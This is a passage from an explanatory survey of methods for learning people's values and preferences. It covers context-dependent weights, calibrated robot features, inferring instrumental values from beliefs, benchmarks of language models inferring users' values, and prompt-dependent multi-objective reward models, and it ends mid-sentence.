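Letting each context have its own weights makes this problem worse. Suppose a driver's commutes fit any efficiency weight between 0.5 and 0.9, and the weekend trips fit any weight between 0.3 and 0.6. If the driver has the same weight on all trips, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6. If the weights can differ, the data fit a driver whose weight drops from 0.9 on commutes to 0.3 on weekend trips just as well as one whose weight is always 0.55.

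Correlated values can also make weights seem to change when they haven't. Suppose an analyst applied the method separately to the weekday and weekend trips of the Shanghai driver who ignores sustainability. Since widely different weights fit this driver's routes, the algorithm could return a sustainability weight of 0.15 for weekdays and 0.3 for weekends, and the analyst might wrongly conclude that the driver cares more about sustainability at weekends. The analyst could also miss a real change, because a driver who moved from ignoring sustainability to weighting all three values equally would take nearly the same routes as before.

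With m values, each additional context adds m − 1 unknown weights. Three values and ten contexts require 20 weights, compared with two for a person whose weights are constant. Limiting the number of contexts, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose, reduces the number of weights to learn, but somebody still has to choose the limit. An algorithm can't choose it by fit alone. In the Swiss study, the algorithm always used as many groups of passengers as the researchers allowed, up to twelve, because each extra group improved the fit. Extra contexts would also improve the fit. One remedy is to start with constant weights and let them change only when that improves predictions of choices not used for learning.

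### A compromise that no weights can choose

Even when weights change with context, some reasonable options can never come first, as the traveller's third route showed. The same happens with three options that score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two values. With weights w and 1 − w, their totals are w, 1 − w and 0.4. One of the first two totals is always at least 0.5, so the compromise option never comes first.

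Many people would still pick the compromise. A firefighter might refuse any plan that completely sacrifices either professionalism or proximity, and (0.4, 0.4) is the only option that avoids this. Ranking options by their worst score also favours the compromise, as does multiplying the two scores, which gives it 0.16 and the others 0.

Linear weights have a good defence when the same choice comes up repeatedly. Someone who alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) averages 0.5 on both values, which is better than taking the compromise every time. That average may be all that matters to a commuter choosing routes. The defence is much less persuasive for a firefighter, who can't make up for abandoning people in one fire by taking extra risks in the next.

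An analyst could also fix the additive model by changing the grounding maps. If each score is replaced by its square root, the compromise gets about 0.63 on both values and ranks first whenever w is between 0.37 and 0.63. But this doesn't carry over easily to sequences of decisions, where a trajectory's score has to be a sum over its steps. The square root of a sum isn't the sum of the square roots, so the state would have to include a running total for each value. Experts' grades also rule out the change, because they determine the differences between scores as well as their order.

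Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues recognise that linear weights are restrictive. A neural network could combine the values in more complicated ways, but the result would be hard to interpret, so they suggest context-dependent linear weights as a compromise between flexibility and readability. The simulations can't show how much this compromise would miss, because all the simulated people have linear weights and would never choose an option like (0.4, 0.4).

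The Swiss passengers were under no such restriction. A single reward function without values reproduced 96.4% of their choices, even though it treated all 388 passengers as one person. A model with three groups and linear weights reproduced 84.5%. Overfitting may explain some of the gap, since a flexible network can learn accidental patterns in 3,492 choices. But Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that the passengers' preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of simple values can capture.

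## Teaching a robot when a feature matters: stable preferences with context-adjusted features

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose handling context by fixing the meaning of each value and letting a person's weights change. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) does the reverse. In its main example, a robot arm works near a stove, and a person wants the arm to keep its distance only when the stove is hot. Heat changes how much distance from the stove matters for safety, while the person's trade-off between safety and efficiency stays the same.

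### Calibrated features

A feature is a measurable property of the robot's situation, such as the distance between its hand and the stove. Write φᵢ(e) for the base feature, which ignores context. A calibrated feature φ′ᵢ(c, e) adjusts it for context c and gives a number between 0 and 1, where a higher number means that the robot respects the feature better. In value-model terms, it is a grounding map that depends on context, for a narrow value such as keeping clear of the stove. The reward is a weighted sum with fixed weights θᵢ:

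R(c, e) = θ₁·φ′₁(c, e) + … + θₘ·φ′ₘ(c, e)

The robot learns the two parts separately, starting with the calibrated features. It shows the person two states and asks which one better respects a feature, such as stove distance, given the context. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues call this a contextual feature query. The states can differ in how hot the stove is as well as where the hand is. A small neural network learns to predict the answers, using the Bradley–Terry model with φ′ᵢ as the score.

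In an ordinary preference query, the person chooses which state they prefer overall. If one state has the hand far from a hot stove but right above a laptop, the answer depends on how much weight the person gives to the stove and to the laptop. The feature query leaves out the laptop, so these weights don't affect the answer.

The person can also answer that the two states are equal. When the stove is off, they may judge that a hand 10 cm away and a hand 60 cm away respect it equally well, and the robot learns from this answer that distance no longer matters. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues multiply the training loss on such answers by ten.

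Once the calibrated features are in place, the robot freezes them and learns the weights from ordinary preference queries.

### When adjusting a feature is the same as adjusting a weight

In the simplest case, calibration multiplies a feature by a number sᵢ(c) that depends only on the context. The reward is then

R(c, e) = Σ θᵢ·[sᵢ(c)·φᵢ(e)] = Σ [θᵢ·sᵢ(c)]·φᵢ(e)

The second form is an additive model with unadjusted features and context-dependent weights wᵢ(c) = θᵢ·sᵢ(c). Suppose a person gives stove distance a weight of 0.6 and speed a weight of 0.4. A short route scores 0.2 on distance and 1 on speed, and a detour scores 0.8 and 0.5. With a hot stove, s = 1 for distance and the detour wins by 0.68 to 0.52. With a barely warm stove, s = 0.2 for distance and the short route wins by about 0.42 to 0.30. Saying that distance matters less for safety near the cooler stove predicts the same choices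 as saying that the weight on distance has dropped from 0.6 to 0.12.

*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* describes a robot that adapts by changing its weights rather than its features. In a home kitchen, a request to keep as far from people as possible raised the robot's average distance from them from 1.42 to 2.01 metres. A calibrated feature for distance from people could have produced the same increase with fixed weights.

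The multiplication needs a sensible zero point. If φ is distance and s rises with heat, then at any given distance φ′ is higher for a hot stove than for a cold one. A robot that could work the controls would gain reward by turning up the heat. Scaling the shortfall from perfect distance avoids this:

φ′(c, e) = 1 − s(c)·[1 − φ(e)]

When the stove is off, s = 0 and every position scores 1. The effective weight on φ is still θ·s(c), because the rest of the formula depends only on the context and cancels when the robot compares options in the same context. The robot would now gain by turning the stove off, which is safer but may not be what the cook wants.

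### What calibration can express beyond a changing weight

A calibrated feature can also change shape with the context. In one of the simulated tasks the robot carries a block, and the heavier the block, the closer to the table it should stay. The formula that Forsey-Smerek and colleagues give their simulated person produces these values of φ′ at three heights, measured as a fraction of the maximum:

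| Block | Height 0.25 | Height 0.5 | Height 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 1 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| Heaviest | 1 | 0.45 | 0 |

Raising the medium block from 0.25 to 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.175, and raising the heaviest block by the same amount adds 0.55, about three times as much. But raising either block from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.45. A context-dependent weight on height can't reproduce the table, because no single multiplier can triple the penalty for the lower range and leave the penalty for the upper range unchanged. A model with changing weights could match the table only by splitting height into bands and giving each band its own weight.

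A feature's relevance can also change by degrees. For example, a calibrated feature can adjust gradually as a stove's temperature changes. *Contextual Reliability* (2023) instead uses a discrete set of contexts in which a predictor has to rely on different features. Its driving example has two contexts, the presence and absence of a pedestrian crossing.

If the two descriptions often agree, the main reason to prefer calibrated features is that the robot can reuse them across tasks. With three features, eight levels of heat and ten tasks with different priorities, learning separate weights for every task and heat level means estimating 3 × 8 × 10 = 240 numbers. If heat has the same effect in every task, the robot needs only 24 multipliers (3 × 8) and 30 fixed weights (3 × 10). This reduction disappears if the effect of heat differs in each task.

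### Tests with simulated people

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues simulated a robot arm at a table with a person, a stove and a laptop nearby. The arm carried a block in one task, a cup in another and a utensil in the third. Each task had three features and two context variables. One context variable was always the heat of the stove, and the other was the block's weight, the cup's fullness or the utensil's sharpness. Each simulated person gave each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, which gives 125 possible sets of preferences per task. The researchers held out ten of these sets for testing.

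The comparison methods were neural networks that learned a shared representation from ordinary preference queries about 1, 10, 25 or 50 sets of preferences. In this first stage, every method got 100 queries if context affected one feature and 300 if it affected all three. Each method then had to learn each held-out set of preferences from a few new preference queries. The table shows how often each method ranked test pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

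| Task and features affected by context | Calibrated, 5 queries | Best rival, 5 queries | Calibrated, 10 queries | Best rival, 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, stove distance only | 80.2% | 65.3% | 84.1% | 69.8% |
| Block, all three | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 77.3% |
| Cup, all three | 80.7% | 71.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| Utensil, all three | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |

The largest gap, about 15 percentage points, is in the top row. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also report that their method needed about a tenth as many preference queries to reach the same accuracy. That figure leaves out the first stage, so a robot that learned only one set of preferences would save much less overall.

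The rival methods were at a disadvantage when context affected a single feature. The calibrated method used all 100 first-stage queries on that feature, while the rival trained on 50 sets of preferences got two queries per set. The margins were mostly smaller when context affected all three features.

As in the firefighter tests, the simulated people behaved just as the method assumes. Their true rewards were sums of calibrated features with fixed weights, and they answered according to the Bradley–Terry model with little noise. When two states differed by 0.1 on a feature, they picked the better one about 88% of the time.

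In the stove example, the learned features failed to capture that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off or the cup is empty. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to random sampling. Their formula makes the stove harmless only at a heat of exactly 0, and a random number between 0 and 1 is almost never exactly 0. The test states came from the same random sample, so the accuracy figures hardly cover this case either.

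### What twelve people taught the robot

In a study, 12 people each taught the robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how the stove's heat should affect its distance from the stove. They answered 100 queries for each feature, which the researchers expected to take eight to ten minutes. The researchers trained one model on the first 25 answers, one on the first 50 and one on all 100. Participants then explored these models and the uncalibrated feature on a screen, without knowing which was which, and rated how well each captured what they wanted.

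On a scale from 4 to 28, the uncalibrated feature averaged 12.3. Calibrated features averaged 19.4 after 25 queries, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100, so most of the benefit came from the first 50. The discrete heat settings in this study included "off", and the failure seen in the simulations did not recur.

These ratings show that people could teach a relationship they recognised as their own. The uncalibrated feature was a weak baseline, though, because participants had been asked in the instructions how context should matter, and that feature ignored context. Participants didn't try the competing methods, and no robot acted on what they had taught.

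People disagreed about the details. For the utensil, six of the 12 gave only the general rule that sharper utensils should stay farther away. Two others added that spoons and spatulas are equally sharp, and one wanted a personal space that no utensil should enter, larger for sharper ones. For the stove, seven gave the corresponding general rule. One of the others wanted the hand to stay outside a fixed circle regardless of context, and another wanted more distance from a hotter stove except when the robot was holding a spatula. The effect of context therefore depends partly on the person, and a robot that learned it from one user could serve another badly.

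### Does the trade-off stay fixed?

Neither experiment tests the claim that the underlying trade-off is stable. The simulations assumed it, and the study participants never said how they would trade one feature against another. Combining the two kinds of query could test it. Feature queries estimate s(c), and ordinary preference queries within one context estimate the effective weight w(c). Dividing w(c) by s(c) gives θ. If θ differs between contexts, the trade-off is not stable.

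A robot looking for a fire extinguisher is a likely case. Brushing past someone is presumably no less of an intrusion during a fire, but most people would accept it for the sake of speed. In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 4,402 ratings of robot journeys from 22 people. For the robot in a fire, the network scored the slowest journeys close to zero and penalised passing close to people only lightly. For a robot carrying samples of a deadly virus, it penalised high speed and gave higher scores for keeping further away from people.

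These scores are the network's predictions for invented scenes, not direct ratings. A language model also turned each description into numbers, including one for how far the robot should keep from people, so some of the pattern may reflect the language model's judgment. Removing the inputs for urgency and preferred speed raised the network's average error only from 0.160 to 0.162, though other inputs may have carried similar information.

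Moral choices, which the robot tasks leave out, provide better evidence. Tusche and Hutcherson (2018), in *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations*, asked people to accept or reject divisions of money between themselves and an anonymous partner. Rejecting a division gave each of them $20. Participants made the altruistic choice 29% of the time when responding naturally, 50% when told to focus on ethics and 67% when told to focus on the partner's feelings. In an additive model fitted to their choices, their own payoff had about eight times the weight of the partner's when they responded naturally, but about 0.6 times when they focused on the partner's feelings.

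Tusche and Hutcherson also scanned participants' brains to find out where the change happened. The instructions altered how well activity in certain regions predicted particular attributes, such as the partner's payoff, but not the signals in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region associated with combining attributes into an overall value. Tusche and Hutcherson conclude that the instructions changed how the brain represents the attributes. This resembles adjusted features more than adjusted weights, but only loosely, because the accuracy of such predictions doesn't measure s(c).

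Even if the brain works this way, the stove is a poor model for choices about money. A hot stove is more dangerous than a cold one, but ten dollars buys the partner the same things whatever the chooser is thinking about. Describing the change as one of relevance, with preferences held fixed, would hide that participants gave another person's interests a different priority.

### Where the features come from

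Calibration needs a list of base features that people can understand. If nobody listed distance from the laptop, queries about the stove will never reveal that it matters. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) let a robot identify which features a person's teaching has left unclear and ask about them, but the robot still works from a list of candidates.

Language models can help select which features matter. In Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks each part of the robot's state as relevant or irrelevant. Training then penalizes the learned reward function if its output changes when only the irrelevant parts change. The method performed up to 15% better than earlier language-based methods while using up to 4.7 times less data. But the marks are binary,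 so they can't represent a stove mattering more as it heats up.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system that uses spoken-style corrections to change the list of features. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", it can add distance from the laptop, broaden that to all electronics and drop an irrelevant bowl from the list. Twelve people who typed corrections rated the system better at understanding their intent than two simpler methods, but the researchers had chosen the preferences they were conveying, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The system uses corrections only to decide which features matter, so when asked to stay "even further" away from the laptop, it ignores the "even further". It also relies on a language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for unusual ones, such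 as an exception for spatulas.

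## Predicting values that a person's choices have never shown

The algorithms described so far learn how much something matters to a person from choices or questions about that thing. But people also care about many things that their choices have never involved. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never had to run away from a scorpion, so his behaviour doesn't show that he wouldn't want one there, yet anyone could predict it. He calls predicting such values from limited evidence the "value generalisation problem".

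This problem would remain even if observers could read people's choices perfectly. Suppose an AI system knew exactly what someone thinks about tuna, van Gogh and the latest tax rise. Many value models would fit all of those attitudes but make different predictions about what the person thinks of scorpions.

Statistics can fill some of the gaps. Spotify, for instance, uses the tastes of people with similar listening histories to predict whether someone will like an unfamiliar band. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this works in general, because many situations are too personal to have close precedents and some outcomes, such as a new kind of catastrophe, have none. The gaps also matter more as systems become more capable, because a system that could affect almost anything would need accurate predictions about almost everything, not just musical taste.

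### One value as a means to another

De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight either. The cousin presumably cares about health and believes that scorpions sting, and so wants to avoid them. Philosophers would say that avoiding scorpions has instrumental value for the cousin, who wants it for the sake of something else. Things that people want for their own sake have intrinsic value.

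The proposal is to infer values from other values in the same way that observers already infer them from actions. The value of an outcome o to a person is

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

where r(o) is the intrinsic value of o, and x₁ to xₙ are other outcomes that o affects. Impact is the expected value with o minus the expected value without it:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)·P(x | o) + V(not x)·P(not x | o)] − [V(x)·P(x | not o) + V(not x)·P(not x | not o)]

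P stands for the person's own beliefs, which may be wrong. Since the probabilities of x and not x add up to 1, the formula simplifies to

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] · [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]

The first bracket is how much the person cares about x, and the second is how much they think o changes the chances of x. The first corresponds to a weight and the second to a score from a grounding map, so this is an additive model in which the person's beliefs supply the grounding maps.

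De Font-Reaulx applies the idea to Miriam, who is deciding whether to get a flu vaccine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that having the flu is worth −10 to her and not having it 0. She thinks she has a 20% chance of catching it without the vaccine and an 8% chance with it, so the impact of vaccination on staying free of flu is 10 × (0.92 − 0.80) = 1.2. If the sore arm and lost hour give vaccination an intrinsic value of −0.3, its total value is 0.9, so she gets the shot.

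An observer who sees Miriam get a flu shot can infer that she wants to avoid the flu, and use that to predict choices nobody has seen, such as whether she would sit next to a coughing colleague. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm could miss this step. It might infer that Miriam finds vaccination rewarding in itself, which explains the shot but gives no reason to expect her to avoid the colleague. A utility function has a similar limitation, because it records how much Miriam values each outcome but not that she values vaccination because it helps her avoid the flu.

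### When a change of belief looks like a change of weight

Suppose that Miriam learns the following winter that she is already immune. She dislikes the flu as much as ever, but vaccination no longer changes her chance of catching it, so she skips the shot. Other people might skip it for different reasons:

| Person | Value of having flu | Believed risk without vaccine | Believed risk with vaccine | Total value of vaccination |
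|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miriam, first winter | −10 | 20% | 8% | 0.9 |
| Miriam, once immune | −10 | 0% | 0% | −0.3 |
| Someone who thinks the vaccine barely works | −10 | 20% | 18% | −0.1 |
| Someone who hardly minds the flu | −2 | 20% | 8% | −0.06 |

Only the last person cares less about avoiding the flu, but an analyst who overlooked beliefs could easily get this wrong. If the analyst assumed that vaccination always cuts the risk by 12 percentage points, Miriam's first choice would imply that her weight on avoiding the flu was above 2.5 (0.3 divided by 0.12), and her second choice would imply that it was below 2.5. The analyst would report that her priorities had changed, although the weight was 10 both times.

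The same could be true of the traveller who gives efficiency more weight on business trips. Perhaps this person always cares the same amount about keeping clients, and believes that arriving late would lose one. The weight on efficiency would then depend on context, but the values behind it would be constant. The two descriptions predict different behaviour if the client cancels the meeting while the traveller is already on the road. A model with a fixed "business trip" weight still predicts the fast route, but a model based on beliefs doesn't.

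The subtraction in the formula matters because, as De Font-Reaulx notes, a standard reinforcement learning calculation would use only the chance of flu after vaccination, and so would value the vaccine equally whether or not the person was already immune. The probabilities also have to describe causes, not just evidence. If doctors vaccinated only frail patients, learning that someone had been vaccinated might raise one's estimate of their flu risk, even though the vaccine lowered it. De Font-Reaulx therefore recommends using the probability of x if somebody intervened to bring about o.

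### What the inference needs

Inferring one value from another requires knowing what the person believes, and choices alone don't reveal this. Miriam's choice to get the shot shows only that her dislike of flu, multiplied by the risk reduction she expects, exceeds 0.3. De Font-Reaulx relies on Bayesian theory of mind, a family of models that estimate beliefs and values together, starting from what the observer already knows. For example, if an observer knows that a shopper hates anchovies and sees him pick up a tin of them, the observer can infer that he probably mistook it for tuna. Without such background knowledge, choices remain ambiguous, and the simplest remedy may be to ask people how likely they think the outcomes are.

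A more serious difficulty is that the proposal needs a set of basic values from which to derive the others. De Font-Reaulx rejects the claim that human values are irreducibly complex, yet his own examples of what people value include Liverpool scoring and the survival of the tiger. Knowing that someone wants to be healthy and safe doesn't help predict whether they value either of these. He cites extensive evidence from neuroscience that the brain computes expected values, which supports the existence of instrumental links but doesn't show that there are few basic values. We are confident that a stranger values health because of what we know about other people, so the prediction still relies partly on statistics. The proposal reduces the number of values that an AI system has to learn from data, but nobody yet knows by how much.

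The sum can also count the same outcome twice, for example if the −10 for flu already includes a week of missed work and missed work is also listed separately. De Font-Reaulx proposes the formula but doesn't test it on data. He also leaves open whether an AI system should help someone smoke if they value smoking only because they wrongly think it harmless.

### Inferring the value or the surface feature

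Predicting a person's new choices requires knowing what mattered to them in their old ones. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options. These doctors all happen to specialise in family medicine. An AI assistant that mistook the specialty for what the patient valued would recommend family doctors even if they didn't explain the options.

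The benchmark deliberately makes a value coincide with a surface feature, such as how often an assistant gives updates. It gives a language model 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user between two AI assistants. In one case, the user always prefers an assistant that avoids harm and gives frequent updates to one that corrects past errors and gives few updates. The test question then swaps the update frequencies, so the harm-avoiding assistant gives few updates and the error-correcting one gives many. If the model predicts that the user will pick the harm-avoiding assistant, it has based its prediction on the value rather than the surface feature.

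The values came from Schwartz's list and from the moral duties described by the philosopher W. D. Ross. The surface features were 20 contrasts that crowdworkers had rated as shallow, such as formal or informal address. The table shows how often nine models followed the value when given the standard question, when required to write out their reasoning, and when prompted to go by the user's underlying values.

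| Model | Standard question | With written reasoning | Told to follow values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |

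The average for the standard question was 30%, so the models usually followed the surface feature. The rate was highest for tradition, at 51%, and much lower for fidelity and self-improvement. Showing 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because the extra examples contained the same coincidence and so gave no further reason to favour either explanation.

For the same reason, the standard question has no correct answer. The user's choices fit a preference for frequent updates exactly as well as a concern about harm, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-based choice isn't always reasonable. In one of their checks, people predicted that choice 91% of the time, but they had been told which value the user preferred, so the check doesn't show what people would infer from the choices alone.

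The last column is stronger evidence of a weakness, because the models followed the value only about a third of the time even though the instruction made the goal clear. They did well on separate tasks that told them which values were involved, so they seem to have trouble working out the value from the choices.

All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and no results for current models appear to be available. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a related test of reward models, which score chatbot replies during training. It tested how well 24 of them rank replies for users with different preferences, and the best picked the right reply 49.27% of the time. The test doesn't separate values from surface features, so it can't show whether the problem found in the Deep Value Benchmark persists.

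An assistant that can ask questions could distinguish between the two explanations by offering the user one choice like the test question. Even 40 more examples of the original kind could not do this.

### Describing a person's values in words

A written description of a person's values can cover situations for which no one has defined a score. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, used a language model to read some of a person's past ratings and write a short "value profile" that might explain them. A second model then predicted the person's other ratings from the profile alone. One question was whether choosing not to get a vaccine is moral. The second model put a 92% probability on "moral" when the profile stressed individual liberty, and 94% on "immoral" when the profile put the collective good above individual needs.

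To measure how much a profile captures, the researchers compared prediction errors. Suppose the model's average error is 1.00 with no information about the person, 0.80 with their ratings and 0.85 with only the profile. The profile then keeps 0.15 of a possible 0.20, or 75%, of the useful information. On the four large datasets in the study, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept over 70%. The profiles were more informative than demographic details on every dataset that included such details, except one about American political opinions, where party affiliation was highly predictive.

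Three of the four large datasets contain ratings by people on political opinions, hate speech and toxic language. The fourth, ValuePrism, consists of moral judgments, and Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty in it as a separate "rater". A good result on ValuePrism shows that a model can recover a single value from judgments based on it, which is easier than describing a person who holds many values at once.

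A profile also has no separate weights. One in the study included that "context and intent matter" to the person, but the second model determines how much this counts in each case. As Sorensen and colleagues point out, several sets of values could explain the same ratings, so the profile may be partly a guess, though users can read and correct it. The predictions were for new questions from the same survey or rating task, so the 70% doesn't measure how well a profile based on someone's reactions to rude messages would predict their views on vaccines.

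### Giving names to the dimensions of choice

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, keep the numerical weights but have a language model propose what they should apply to. They note that a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes, not names near the start of the alphabet. A standard preference model treats both differences as equally plausible reasons. Their method, called weights to words, narrows down the reasons in five steps:

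1. Sample pairs of options, such as two films.
2. Ask a language model for reasons to choose each one.
3. Have it condense the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "emotional depth".
4. Have it compare options on each dimension, and turn the comparisons into scores with a Bradley–Terry model.
5. Find a direction that predicts these scores in the options' embeddings, the lists of 4,096 numbers with which another language model represents each option's text.

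The steps produce a list of values (or at least of considerations) and a grounding map for each. A person's own choices then set the weights.

In two preregistered experiments, 450 people each made 20 choices about moral dilemmas and 449 each made 20 choices about films. Among participants who only made choices, models using the ten named dimensions predicted choices left out of the fitting more accurately than models using ten random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Random dimensions are a weak baseline because ten random directions out of 4,096 capture on average only about 0.24% of the variation between options. A stronger baseline uses the ten directions along which the options vary most. The named dimensions predicted better than these for dilemmas and about as well for films, so making the model readable did not reduce accuracy.

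Other participants saw what the model had inferred after each choice, and in one version they could confirm or remove each inference. This improved accuracy by a further 4.5 points on dilemmas but made no clear difference on films (−0.7 points, within the margin of error). Yet participants in the film experiment clearly preferred the summaries based on their corrections. People's approval of a description of their values is therefore weak evidence that it predicts their choices.

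The named dimensions covered only about 15% of the variation between dilemmas or films, and 6% of the variation between chatbot replies. This low coverage is less serious than it looks, because most differences between two films may not matter to anyone. A bigger limitation for the generalisation problem is that the method finds new dimensions for each domain. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not study whether these dimensions transfer, so a person's weight on "emotional depth" in films can't be used to predict their choices about scorpions.

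### Would a few dimensions make values learnable?

All of these methods would have an easier task if human values varied along only a few dimensions. The online post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that values can be learned only because evolution squeezed human motivation through a small number of channels. It relies on a result from 2004, in which Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed how many demonstrations are enough for inverse reinforcement learning:

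m ≥ 2k / [ε(1 − γ)]² · log(2k/δ)

Here m is the number of demonstrations, k the number of features in the reward function, ε the acceptable error, δ the acceptable chance of failure, and γ a number below 1 that is higher when the future matters more. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, a thousand features require about 21 billion demonstrations and ten features about 120 million. The post concludes that alignment would be hopeless with a thousand features and might be possible with ten.

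The conclusion doesn't follow, because the formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, and far fewer may be enough. No individual could provide even the 120 million demonstrations it gives for ten features, yet researchers estimate people's weights from a handful of answers. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, model each user's preferences as a weighted sum of shared "base" reward functions. Their system picks the questions that would most reduce uncertainty about the user's weights, and needs only 10 to 20 answers. In a test, real users preferred the personalised replies to GPT-4o's default replies in 67% of comparisons. Some of that advantage could come from tastes that most users share.

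The system needs only a few answers from a user because it has already learned the base functions from many other users. A commenter on the post makes the related objection that having few dimensions makes the weights easy to learn, but not necessarily the meanings of the values. A language model may represent "elephant" as a single direction among its internal numbers, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. Likewise, a person might need only ten weights while each of the ten grounding maps is very complicated.

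The number of dimensions may depend on the subject. When Sorensen and colleagues replaced individual profiles with two shared ones, the shared profiles kept 60% of the useful information about toxicity ratings and 51% for political opinions, but much less for hate speech and for ValuePrism.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) found that one dimension was enough for chatbot replies. Its model splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part. On the Community Alignment dataset, the model predicted about 67% of choices correctly, and deleting the personal parts changed this by less than a tenth of a point. Personal weights also showed no reliable benefit on a second dataset, PRISM. The method can find large personal differences, since in an artificial population a user's own weights did 40 points better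 than another user's. The paper also reports that a preprocessing bug affected the higher accuracy figures published for LoRe, an earlier method of this kind.

This doesn't show that people share the same values. Yao and colleagues found that users choosing between chatbot replies mostly care about helpfulness, and users largely agree on what is helpful. The result does suggest that other studies should test each participant's weights against weights shared by everyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't do this in their main comparisons, which varied the dimensions instead, so some of their model's accuracy may also reflect common preferences.

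The post proposes a test that involves asking someone many questions about their values and tracking how well a model predicts the next answer. If there are few dimensions, accuracy should climb quickly and then level off. The post puts the leveling-off point somewhere between k·log k and k² comparisons for k dimensions, and suggests about 150 for ten dimensions. For k = 10, the two formulas give about 23 and 100, up to unknown constants, so 150 is only a rough guess.

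The model in such a test must be able to use many more than ten dimensions, or its accuracy will level off regardless of the person. Existing results don't settle the question. In the weights-to-words experiments, accuracy was still rising as participants approached 20 choices, but the model was limited to ten dimensions. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted personal weights for new users from 5 to 50 comparisons, the weights never did better than the shared ones, so there was no improvement that could level off. The questions also need to cover many subjects, since accuracy on films could level off once the model had learned someone's taste in films. A more demanding test would leave out one subject and check whether a person's answers about the others predict their answers about it.

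## Language models that select and weigh values for each prompt

A single set of weights is unlikely to suit every request a chatbot gets. Safety, for example, matters much more in a reply about mixing cleaning products than in one about algebra. Since 2023, researchers have built systems that select the relevant values for each prompt or adjust the weights to it. In these systems, the prompt is the context and the possible replies are the options, but it is less clear whose values the weights describe.

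### Two origins: a list of values and a set of weights

In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained a language model called Kaleido to list the considerations that bear on a described act. In one of their examples, telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, honesty counts against the lie, the friend's well-being counts in favor of it, and economic well-being is irrelevant. For each new situation, the system generates 100 candidate values, rights and duties, drops the irrelevant and repetitive ones, and labels the rest as supporting the act, opposing it or possibly doing either.

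The relevance score serves as Dietrich and List's relevance function, and the label is a crude grounding map that records only a direction. Kaleido assigns no weights to values, so it can't determine whether honesty outweighs the friend's well-being. The relevance score can't serve as a weight because it measures the model's confidence that a value is relevant to the situation. Honesty is clearly relevant to a lie about a haircut, but many people would give it little weight there.

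Kaleido learned which values are relevant to a situation from GPT-4, which wrote the 218,000 values, rights and duties in the ValuePrism dataset for 31,000 situations that people had described. A value counted as relevant if GPT-4 had listed it for that situation, and the irrelevant examples came from its lists for other situations. When Sorensen and colleagues checked a tenth of the data, all three annotators approved 91% of the items, and crowdworkers who could add missing values did so only 0.35% of the time. These results show that people accept GPT-4's lists, but not that the lists contain the reasons people act on, since it is easier to agree with a suggested consideration than to think of it.

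Prompt-dependent weights came from work on reward models. An ordinary reward model gives each reply one number and no explanation, so developers may not notice that it favours long replies over helpful ones. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model that scores each reply on 19 objectives, such as helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and the readability of code. It combines the scores using weights that depend on the prompt.

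They trained it in two stages. They first added a layer to an existing reward model and fitted it to ratings from eight datasets, which gave them the 19 grounding maps. They then froze these maps and trained a small "gating network" that turns a prompt into 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. They trained this network on about a million pairs of replies, each with one reply marked as better, and used the Bradley–Terry model to adjust the weights until the better replies tended to score higher. Nobody specified which objectives should matter for which prompts.

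The total score of reply e to prompt c is

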